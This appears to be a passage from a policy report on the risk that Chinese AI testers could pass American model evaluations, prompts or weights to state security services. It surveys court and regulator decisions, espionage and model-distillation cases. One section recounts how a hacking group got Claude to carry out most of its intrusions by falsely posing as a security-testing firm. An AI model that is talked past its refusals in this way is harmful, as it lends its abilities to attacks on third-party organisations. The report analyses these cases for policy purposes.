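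Reports sent through the internet regulator could reach more senior officials. The Cyberspace Administration answers to a Party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a senior position, and Cai also sits on the Central National Security Commission. The Asia Society expects that assessments of AI threats from the Cyberspace Administration and related security channels would move quickly to the top leadership, though no published document traces such an assessment. If CNCERT/CC tested a foreign model for the regulator and found it dangerous, its findings would have a short route to people who also oversee national security.

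Since 2018, a commission under the military leadership has run "rapid response groups" that look for commercial breakthroughs and put the developers in touch with military users. Public records show that the groups have worked in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. The Asia Society regards them as a direct way for the military to follow advanced AI and send assessments up the chain of command. Their stated interest is in useful technology, so a tester's detailed knowledge of an American model's hacking skills would be useful to them.

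At universities, the Party is the more likely channel. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. Professors are also one of the main ways policy ideas reach the leadership. Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The Foreign Ministry relies heavily on his institute because it has few technical experts of its own. If a Tsinghua laboratory found that an unreleased model could disable power stations, a professor could easily put this in a policy memo without thinking of it as intelligence.

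Such a memo could harm a developer as much as a formal demand. Officers need approval to make one, but a university official can ask a colleague for a briefing without it. Since nobody would have given an order, there would be nothing to challenge and no penalty to appeal.

Money and careers probably add to the pressure, although the evidence is circumstantial. The state backs BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and CnAISDA's launch raised the political standing of its members. A researcher who wanted to keep a grant or a seat on an advisory committee would have reason to cooperate before anyone invoked a law. Officials can also withdraw their support, as MIIT did when it suspended Alibaba Cloud over the Log4j flaw.

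Test results would not necessarily reach the MSS through these channels. An institute's report might go unread at a ministry, and a professor's memo might concern the need for safety rules rather than test results. But a developer who considered only whether the intelligence laws required disclosure would overlook the usual ways information moves between Chinese researchers and officials.

### Reasons for restraint

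China also has something to lose from misusing a tester. Singer and colleagues think that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions of AI. CnAISDA's main work is to represent China abroad, and a proven leak would damage that work. China is still outside the Network, and its scientists would find it much harder to argue for a place if one of them had passed a developer's secrets to the MSS.

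The scientists would lose a great deal. Yao is one of the main organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western researchers have jointly warned of AI that escapes human control. Zeng Yi contributed to the International AI Safety Report, an attempt to build scientific consensus across countries. Xue runs a master's programme in which about 80 per cent of the students come from outside China. Singer and colleagues judge that such experts' concern about catastrophic risk appears genuine. People who fear that a model might help someone make a pathogen have their own reasons to keep secret a prompt that gets the model to do so.

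The government has reputational reasons as well. Chen's article criticised "closed-source ecosystems" and called AI an international public good. Martin reads this as presenting China as the open alternative to a Western monopoly. Chen also called for more effective international cooperation. A scandal over stolen test results would undermine that message, particularly in the countries China hopes to attract to its own AI organisation.

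How much the risk of a scandal would restrain the MSS depends on who would be harmed and whether anyone would find out. A scandal would hurt the scientists and diplomats, but the MSS would decide whether to ask for the logs, and it would gain the information. The duty of secrecy in the National Intelligence Law also makes exposure less likely. An official might reasonably conclude that a quiet request would not harm China's reputation at all.

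The chance of discovery also varies with what leaks. If hackers used the prompt or the email flaw a month later, the developer could not easily tell whether the tester had leaked it or someone else had found it independently. Microsoft faced that uncertainty after the SharePoint attacks. Weights are easier to trace, at least when very few organisations hold them. If a copy of an unreleased model turned up in China and only one Chinese institute had ever received it, the developer would immediately suspect that institute. Fear of exposure should therefore protect the weights better than the scores or the prompts if the thief wants to use the model openly, but it would do much less to deter an intelligence service that intended to run its copy in secret.

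A tester that hopes to examine every new model for ten years also has a reason to behave well on the first one, because misconduct could end its access to the rest. That reason would weaken if Beijing expected Washington to end the arrangement soon anyway, or if a single model were valuable enough to justify losing the others.

Chinese writing on cooperation usually makes an exception for security. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a People's Daily article of 1 December, Zhang (2026) wants countries to work together on safety testing and share information about risks, as long as China protects its national security and development interests. Zhang Hongshi heads a provincial academy of social sciences and does not make policy, but Gao expects the government to take a similar line. He thinks Beijing will never give up political security or control over data in exchange for an international agreement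 on AI safety.

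## How foreign courts and regulators have judged these laws

No foreign court or regulator has ruled on a Chinese body that tests AI models. The closest decisions concern TikTok, the video app that the Chinese company ByteDance built, and the laboratories that check phones and routers before they go on sale in the United States. In each case, the court or regulator had to judge how Chinese law might affect information that a Chinese-linked organisation could see. None of the decisions analyses the laws in detail, largely because the legal tests did not require it.

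### The US Supreme Court on TikTok

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control of the app there. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated the constitutional right to free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025 in *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland*. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government's interest here was in stopping China from collecting the personal data of 170 million American users.

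The justices wrote very little about Chinese law in the opinion. They relied mainly on a House of Representatives report, which said that ByteDance had to "assist or cooperate" with China's intelligence work and that the Chinese government had the power to access the company's private data. They did not examine the articles of any statute or compare expert opinions on them.

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because it had better ways to get the same information. The US Supreme Court answered that judges owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions about national security, and that the record showed a long Chinese effort to gather data on Americans. It concluded that Congress could reasonably infer that China might use ByteDance to do this, "even if China has not yet leveraged its relationship" with the company.

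If the US government barred a Chinese institute from testing American models, it would therefore probably not have to prove that the MSS had ever asked a tester for anything. The institute might not even be able to raise this argument, since the Court also noted that foreign organisations operating abroad have no free-speech rights under the US Constitution. But the justices stressed that their decision was narrow. It rested on TikTok's size, the sensitivity of its data and its exposure to Chinese control, and they said that a law aimed at anyone else would need a separate inquiry.

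The ruling still stands, but the ban was never fully enforced. President Trump repeatedly postponed it, and in January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business, with ByteDance as a minority shareholder.

### The Irish regulator and the Irish courts

European data protection law requires a more direct assessment of foreign law. If the European Commission has not approved a country, a company may send personal data there only if the data keeps a level of protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Commission has not approved China. TikTok has its main European establishment in Ireland, so the Irish regulator led the case.

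TikTok said it stored Europeans' data in Singapore and the United States, but it let ByteDance staff in China read some of it remotely. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) found that TikTok had failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate that the data was well enough protected. It fined the company 485 million euros for the transfers and 45 million for a privacy policy that had not told users about China, and ordered it to suspend the transfers.

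TikTok accepted in its own assessment that parts of the Chinese legal system ruled out equivalence with EU law. The laws it considered included the National Intelligence Law, the Counter-Espionage Law and the Cybersecurity Law.

TikTok argued that Chinese authorities cannot lawfully compel anyone in China to provide data stored elsewhere, so Europeans' data stayed out of their reach even when employees in China accessed it remotely. The commission replied that when employees in China open a file remotely, computers in China process it. TikTok's barrister told the High Court in March 2026 that the commission's worry about disclosure was "misplaced", according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026).

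The same argument would come up if a researcher in Shanghai tested a model that runs in California. On TikTok's view, the Chinese state could not demand the developer's files, or perhaps anything the researcher had only read on a screen. Even that view would not protect answers she had saved in China.

In April 2025 TikTok also told the commission that its earlier statements to the inquiry had been inaccurate, because some European data had been stored on servers in China. The commission opened a second inquiry that July. A foreign developer that relies on a Chinese partner's assurance about where data is stored runs the same risk of being wrong, even if the partner gives the assurance in good faith.

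TikTok appealed, telling the High Court that complying with the suspension would cost billions of euros (Mulcahy, 2025, *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*). The judge put the order on hold in November 2025. RTÉ reports that he considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and that the Irish Supreme Court left the hold in place in April 2026.

The High Court decided the appeal on 3 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate*, the judge upheld both findings against TikTok. He held that the regulator did not have to study Chinese law independently, because a gap in the company's own assessment was enough to establish a breach. But he found that the regulator was wrong to refuse to consider TikTok's third expert opinion on Chinese law, and had given no basis for concluding that the company's extra privacy measures made no difference to the orders.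 He cancelled the suspension order and sent the question back.

By the end of June the commission was reconsidering the ban, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). The June ruling also upheld the commission's power to fine TikTok but left the amount to be decided later, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The court gave a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June.

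The case therefore leaves TikTok's territorial reading unproven but not disproved. It also has limited direct force for AI testing, because European rules on data transfers protect only personal data. The court's approach to uncertainty is still relevant, however. The company that wanted to send data to China had to show that the data would be safe there, and a thin analysis of Chinese law counted against it.

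### The American rule on testing laboratories

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has addressed the testers themselves. Devices such as phones and routers generally need its authorisation before they can be sold in the United States. A manufacturer sends a new phone to a recognised laboratory, which takes measurements such as the phone's radio signal strength and the interference it causes. A certification body then reviews the results and approves the phone. Accreditation bodies check that the laboratories are competent.

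In May 2025 the FCC voted 4–0 to exclude any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. Prohibited entities include companies that US agencies have listed as security threats and the governments of countries that the United States designates as foreign adversaries, including China.

A stake of 10 per cent is enough to count as ownership, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Votes to Block Foreign-Controlled ‘Bad Labs’* (2025). If a German company owned 88 per cent of a laboratory in Shenzhen and a Chinese ministry owned the other 12 per cent, the laboratory would fail the ownership test. To make the test enforceable, the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* requires every recognised organisation to certify that no prohibited entity owns, controls or directs it, and to report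 anyone who holds 5 per cent or more of its shares or votes.

The FCC judges a laboratory by who owns or directs it. It does not have to show that the laboratory has leaked anything, or decide what Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires. An AI tester that the Chinese state owned or directed would fail the same test almost by definition.

The FCC moved against seven laboratories in September 2025. In February 2026 it withdrew recognition from four in mainland China and began proceedings against two more. *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) names the four. One of them, Telecommunication Technology Labs, appears to be part of CAICT, the ministry institute that also tests AI models. Another is named after both TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, and CCIC, a Chinese state inspection group. By 30 April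 the FCC had withdrawn or denied recognition for 23 laboratories in all (FCC, 2026).

### From ownership to location

The 2025 rule left out privately owned laboratories in China, although Chinese law binds them too. In a notice published that July, the FCC (2025) asked for comments on whether to extend the ban to organisations "subject to the jurisdiction" of a foreign adversary. This would have barred a private laboratory in Shenzhen because of what Chinese law allows the government to order it to do. The question also suggests that the FCC did not think a general legal duty to help the state was enough to put a laboratory under the state's "direction".

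The FCC eventually covered private laboratories with rules based on the country where they operate. In April 2026 it created a fast track for devices tested in the United States or a country that has a suitable agreement with it, and proposed to stop recognising laboratories anywhere else. It adopted the ban on 29 October. The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* reports that from December 2028 the FCC will reject laboratories in countries, including China, that do not give American laboratories reciprocal treatment.

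The October vote is poor evidence of what American officials think Chinese law requires of a private laboratory, because reciprocity is a trade principle that a country can fail to meet without having an intelligence law. But FCC chair Brendan Carr also gave security reasons. He said that Chinese laboratories see confidential information about products "often months before the devices enter the market", and could let insecure equipment through or steal intellectual property.

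The worry about early information applies at least as strongly to AI testing. Many phones are assembled in China, so a Chinese laboratory may not be the only organisation there that sees a new one early, but an unreleased American model need not pass through China at all. The worry about insecure equipment applies much less, because a Chinese institute that tested an American model would have no power to approve it for sale in the United States.

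### What the laboratories and manufacturers said

Five of the seven laboratories that the FCC challenged in September 2025 replied that they were no threat and asked the agency to reconsider, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025). The Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications Technology said a state-owned laboratory that meets international standards "does not pose a threat" to American security. Another laboratory said a German firm actually controlled it.

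The argument from standards is weaker than it sounds. ISO/IEC 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to keep customers' information confidential but allows disclosures that the law requires. The laboratory must notify the customer of such a disclosure unless the law forbids it. A laboratory in Chongqing could therefore hand a customer's files to the MSS without telling the customer and still meet the standard. A similar certificate from an AI tester would give customers very little assurance that their information would be kept from the MSS.

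The German argument is better, because a foreign majority owner may really run a laboratory and have its own reputation to protect. The 10 per cent rule does not account for this, which makes it easy to apply and hard to evade, but it also excludes some laboratories that the Chinese state does not control in practice.

American technology and telecoms trade groups objected instead that the wider ban would reduce the world's testing capacity. The FCC had estimated that laboratories in China tested about 75 per cent of newly certified devices, and Carr later put the figure for 2025 at 82 per cent. Only about 4 per cent of devices go through laboratories in the United States. Carr thought it would be good if more testing moved there. The long delay before the ban starts gives companies time to find alternatives.

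Democrats and Republicans on the FCC agreed about most of this, and the original proposal came from a Democratic chair. They were willing to disrupt a large industry over a risk they described mostly in terms of what laboratories could do. No American AI developer depends on Chinese testers, so excluding them would cause much less disruption. The same government seems unlikely to let CAICT examine an unreleased model after stopping CAICT's laboratory from testing phones. However, the FCC rule does not apply to AI models, and a president who wanted an exchange with Beijing could choose differently.

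### Whether anyone found that access had occurred

None of these decisions rests on a finding that Chinese officers used the laws to obtain the information in question. The Supreme Court assumed that China might not yet have done so, and said it relied only on the public record, not the classified evidence the government had filed. In its summary, the Irish commission found that TikTok had failed to prove adequate protection, but not that the Chinese state had read anyone's data. TikTok says the Chinese authorities have never asked it for European users' data and that it has never provided any. Carr warned about what laboratories "could" do.

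The lack of a proven handover of data is some evidence in TikTok's favor, because American and European officials investigated the company for years and proof would have made their cases much easier. But the National Intelligence Law's duty of secrecy weakens this evidence, since a company that had received a request might have to deny it. The court record therefore supports a claim about legal exposure, but it gives an AI developer almost no basis for estimating how often the MSS would use its powers against a tester.

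### Other governments compel help too

The United States and Britain also force companies to help their intelligence services, and three of their powers make the best comparison with China's laws. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renewed with changes in 2024, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American service providers. National security letters are written demands from the FBI for certain records. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue notices requiring telecoms operators to maintain the technical ability to carry out surveillance warrants, or to take other steps for national security.

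| | Section 702 | National security letters | UK notices | Chinese laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Electronic communication service providers, a category Congress widened in 2024 | Mainly phone and internet companies, banks and credit agencies | Telecoms operators, including some abroad | All organisations and citizens |
| Purpose | Foreign intelligence about non-Americans abroad | Terrorism and counter-espionage investigations | Ability to carry out warrants, or national security | Intelligence work, national security and criminal investigations |
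| Who approves | Two senior officials, with yearly review by a special court | A senior FBI official | A minister and a judicial commissioner | The security services or police, under internal procedures |
| Can the recipient challenge it? | Yes, in the special court | Yes, in a federal court | Yes, by asking for a review, and before a tribunal | Complaints, and lawsuits over some penalties and compulsory measures |
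| What is published | Yearly figures and edited court rulings | Yearly figures | Oversight reports, but rarely individual notices | No comparable figures |

The American and Chinese powers are most alike in purpose and secrecy. "Foreign intelligence" under Section 702 can include information about another country's foreign policy, which is nearly as broad as the purposes in the Chinese law. The special court approves the general rules for collection but not each foreign target. The FBI can send a national security letter without a judge's approval. Under all three powers, the government can also stop a company from telling its customers what it has had to do.

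European judges have taken these similarities seriously. The test that the Irish commission applied to TikTok comes from *Schrems II*, a 2020 judgment of the EU's highest court about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. Five years before the TikTok decision, the court found that American surveillance law failed this test, and it struck down an agreement on sending data to American companies partly because of Section 702.

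The American and British powers differ most from China's in who must help. They name types of business, although the 2024 change to Section 702 made its list harder to interpret and could bring in some companies that merely have access to communications equipment. A university laboratory that tests AI models would normally be very different from the banks and phone companies these powers cover. Neither country has a general law requiring every citizen and organisation to support intelligence work on request.

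Recipients can also challenge demands in court, and some have. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with demands under a law that preceded Section 702. It lost, and the US government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. In 2025 Apple challenged a British notice that reportedly demanded access to its users' encrypted backups, and the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. The litigation eventually showed outsiders how the governments interpreted their own powers, but no published Chinese ruling does this for Article 7.

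These legal differences matter less if the tester belongs to the government. The American and British governments can learn what their own AI institutes find without using surveillance laws. A Chinese company that gave either institute an unreleased model would have good reason to expect that the security services could learn the results. The case for treating a Chinese tester differently is therefore stronger if it is a university laboratory or a private company than if it is a ministry's own institute, because American and British laboratories and companies would have more room than their Chinese counterparts to refuse government requests for results.

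### Beijing's answer

In February 2019, during the dispute over Huawei, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Geng Shuang made a similar comparison, saying that many countries require organisations and individuals to cooperate with intelligence work. He added that the Chinese law requires this work to respect human rights and people's legitimate interests. That accurately describes Article 8, but leaves open who would enforce the article against the MSS.

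In March 2023, after TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had never asked companies or individuals to break local laws by collecting or providing data located abroad, and never would. The government's 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security had proposed that states should not obtain data located in another country through companies or individuals without that country's permission.

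These statements have some value, although no Chinese court could enforce a spokesperson's answer. They publicly commit the government to a position, so a proven breach would embarrass it, and an American negotiator could quote them when asking for terms on testing.

The wording also leaves a large gap for AI testing, because both statements concern data located abroad. If an American developer let a Chinese institute test its model and keep the results, the institute would have obtained the logs with permission and would store them on a server in China. An officer could then request them without contradicting either Geng's or Mao's statement.

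## Espionage and model copying cases involving AI firms

The decisions on TikTok and the testing laboratories were about what might happen. In other cases, people took, or tried to take, information from American AI companies, and prosecutors or the companies have linked them to China. If Chinese law regularly led people to pass such information to the state, these cases might contain some evidence of it.

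Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied company files while setting up a business in China. Anthropic says that three Chinese AI developers used thousands of fake accounts to copy the abilities of its models. Hackers sent malicious emails to OpenAI's staff. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model Claude to break into other organisations, a case of model misuse rather than theft from an AI laboratory.

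| | Linwei Ding | Distillation campaigns | OpenAI phishing | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | A Google engineer | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Anthropic | Hackers whom OpenAI suspected of being based in China | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic |
| What did they take? | Confidential files on Google's AI chips and data centres | Answers from over 16 million exchanges with Claude | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Data from a few outside organisations, but none of Anthropic's secrets |
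| By what route? | His access as an employee | Fraudulent customer accounts | Emails with a malicious attachment | Customer accounts and a false story about security testing |
| What ties it to the Chinese state? | An application to a Shanghai talent plan, and plans to help two state-controlled entities | State support for Chinese developers | Only the group's suspected location | Anthropic's attribution |
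| Has a court ruled? | Guilty of theft, acquitted of espionage, appeals pending | No known ruling | No known ruling | No known ruling |
| Did lawful testing access or a Chinese legal order play a part? | Neither appears in the prosecutors' account | Neither appears in Anthropic's account | Neither appears in OpenAI's account | Neither, though the hackers pretended to be testers |

### Linwei Ding and Google

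Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023 he copied confidential material. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that he pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government singled out 105 of them as the confidential core of the case. The stolen trade secrets covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a large model.

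Around June 2022, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document from November 2023 about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to prosecutors, he did not tell Google about either company, and an intern used his identity card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

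Prosecutors first indicted him in March 2024. By February 2025 they had charged him with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's *8.141A Economic Espionage*, the model instruction for juries in California's federal courts, the government must prove for economic espionage that the defendant intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to one. Theft of trade secrets does not require a link to a foreign state.

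Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria refused because the statute does not require a government to have done so. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had read the statute the same way in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024), where it upheld an engineer's conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage. A conviction on this charge therefore does not prove that anyone in Beijing asked for the information, since the thief may have decided on his own to help the state.

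### The evidence of state benefit

In January 2026, after an eleven-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he cited Beijing's AI policies in presentations to investors and applied in late 2023 to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai. Such plans encourage skilled people to bring their expertise to China. Ding wrote in his application that he wanted to help the country reach an international level in computing power. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government by working on an AI supercomputer for them and developing custom chips.

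Ding had uploaded the files by the spring of 2023, but the contacts with state bodies that the prosecutors relied on took place in September and October. At a hearing after the trial, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in the autumn. The prosecutors answered that he could have conceived the plan as early as May 2022. They also pointed to the download in December 2023, when he was already in touch with the state bodies, but Chhabria told them they had never presented that download to the jury as a theft.

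Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026 and let the theft convictions stand. Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which does not suggest that an intelligence service planned it. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that prosecutors never proved Ding was working for China. That is true but slightly too broad as a summary of the ruling, since the law did not require them to prove it. Chhabria ruled on what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. He did not find that the later approaches to state bodies never happened.

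On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while the defence wanted home confinement. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect the seriousness of a "systematic" theft. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

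The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme) and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning of the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

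Ding is a Chinese citizen, so if Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law applies to citizens abroad, it bound him throughout. Yet the Justice Department's summary of the trial evidence does not mention any official invoking that duty or any other. Ding approached the state himself because he wanted money and standing for his company. The Justice Department has argued that talent programmes give researchers abroad an incentive to send their knowledge to China, and such an incentive works without a legal order.

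Ding had years of access to design documents that a tester doesn't need to measure whether a model can hack a network. A tester with the same ambitions would find much less to copy, unless the developer had handed over the weights. But like Ding, a tester's staff have private motives as well as legal duties. A researcher in Shanghai who tested an unreleased American model might use what she learned to start a company, and the state could benefit from that even if the MSS never heard of the test.

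### Copying a model through its answers

The distillation cases are closer to testing because the people involved, like testers, sent a model large numbers of questions and kept the answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which broke its terms of service and regional access restrictions. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account may not have looked different from a busy customer's.

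VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's prompts focused on reasoning and getting around censorship, and Moonshot's on using software tools and interpreting images. The accounts mixed the copying with legitimate requests and went through proxy services, which resell access to American models and hide the customer's location. MiniMax switched to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

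To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment patterns and metadata that pointed to particular researchers. An internet address is weak evidence when the traffic comes through a proxy that thousands of people share. Metadata that matches a named employee of a Chinese laboratory is much stronger evidence, particularly if the payments lead to the same place. But Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, holds the logs, and outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

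Another limit is that the logs record what someone asked Claude but not what happened to the answers, which has to be inferred. Most developers compare their models with competitors' models, and one might send a hundred thousand questions to do so. Thirteen million exchanges are hard to explain that way. DeepSeek's 150,000 are less clear-cut, so the case for copying there depends more on the content of the prompts.

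DeepSeek had denied an earlier accusation of this kind from OpenAI, which said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In documents published with a paper in Nature that September, DeepSeek said its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages it trained on would have included some text written by AI. That denial was about OpenAI's models and came before Anthropic's accusation, so it does not answer Anthropic's accusation. The commerce ministry's statement about Ding does not answer it either, because it was a general defence of Chinese AI.

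No court appears to have tested Anthropic's claims, and it is unclear how a court would classify the offence. Creating accounts under false names to get around a ban is a breach of contract and perhaps fraud. It is harder to treat the models' answers as trade secrets, since Anthropic sells them to any qualifying customer.

### The House report of November 2026

The White House has since also accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and has promised to share intelligence about it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month joint investigation. The committees mainly examined why American companies use Chinese models, and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool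 Cursor.

According to the foreword, federal investigations have found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. The charge therefore no longer depends only on claims by companies that compete with those developers. The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so some of the evidence may not be public. Readers without a security clearance cannot tell how much the government found independently and how much it learned from the companies.

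The committees go further, finding that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The number of exchanges cannot establish this, because it measures only how much material the developers collected. The effect depends on how they used it and how good their models would have been without it. Chinese laboratories also employ strong researchers and publish original methods. The committees say in the same finding that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, so not all of the help comes from fraudulent accounts.

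The foreword also moves rather quickly from describing what companies did to saying that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The committees have evidence that the state wants these companies to succeed. They cite state investment funds, state-owned shareholders, subsidised computing power and a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". This gives the state a reason to welcome distillation, but a private developer trying to catch up with a stronger competitor would want the answers anyway, and no official would have to order it to collect them.

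According to the committees, an American developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If Chinese developers reach the same abilities within months, what a tester learns from an early look at an American model gives the Chinese state only a short lead. A few months could still be long enough to use a software flaw or a prompt that defeats a safeguard.

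### Why a distiller would want a tester's place

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the Chinese developers needed proxies and thousands of accounts to use it. A tester with permission would need neither. If the Shanghai institute wrote 3,000 test questions and ran each one fifty times, it would collect 150,000 answers, as many as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, all with the model developer's permission. If the institute passed those answers to a Chinese AI company, that company could train on them.

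A tester's answers might be less useful for copying a model than the ones DeepSeek collected. Someone who wants to copy a model's reasoning chooses prompts that draw it out across many subjects, while a tester would ask mostly about dangerous subjects and get many refusals. But a tester with pre-release access would have the model weeks before its release, and MiniMax wanted the newest version of Claude enough to switch to it within a day of its release.

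The developer would also know who was sending the questions and how many to expect, which it doesn't know with anonymous customers. A sudden rise in volume or a run of prompts unrelated to the agreed test would therefore stand out.

### Hackers who target AI firms or use their models

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it called SweetSpecter, which it suspected was based in China, had sent phishing emails to its employees' work and personal addresses. The senders pretended to be ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file that would have installed spyware. OpenAI said its security systems had stopped the emails to work addresses before they reached anyone's inbox. The attempt is weak evidence of Chinese state involvement, because a group based in China may work for a government agency, a contractor or itself.

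In November 2025, Anthropic said with high confidence that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Claude carried out most of the technical work by itself. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for others to check its account.

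Like the distillers, GTG-1002's operators used Claude as customers. They did not steal the model or learn how Anthropic had built it. The case is relevant because they got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for a legitimate cybersecurity company that was testing its clients' defences. Developers sometimes give real testers less restricted versions of their models. GTG-1002 would not have needed this lie with such a version, so a spy would have good reason to pose as a tester or to recruit one.

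### Which cases come to light

These cases cannot be treated as a representative sample, because prosecutors and companies choose what to investigate and announce, and they have been looking hard for Chinese espionage for years.

The US Justice Department started its China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft. Many of its cases concerned other conduct, usually academics' failure to disclose links with Chinese institutions. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and found that only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers both of Ding's alleged crimes.

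Some of the prosecutions failed. Investigators suspected Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of spying, but prosecutors charged him with hiding his work for a Chinese university while he had NASA funding. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him on every count. LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reproduces the judge's order under a headline calling it a humiliation for the programme. Four months later prosecutors dropped similar charges against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT.

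The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022 and promised to pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. According to The Wire China, Ding's alleged theft of critical technology from a leading company was exactly the sort of case the department then wanted. But even cases that looked strong have since failed. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reports that in 2026 the department dropped a fifteen-year-old case against a group of Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial. It had accused them of stealing the chemical company DuPont's method for making a white pigment.

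In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He did not think this was a reason to throw out the charges, and a jury later convicted Ding of theft. But if prosecutors overlook engineers who take files to start-ups in France, for example, case counts will make Chinese behaviour look more unusual than it is.

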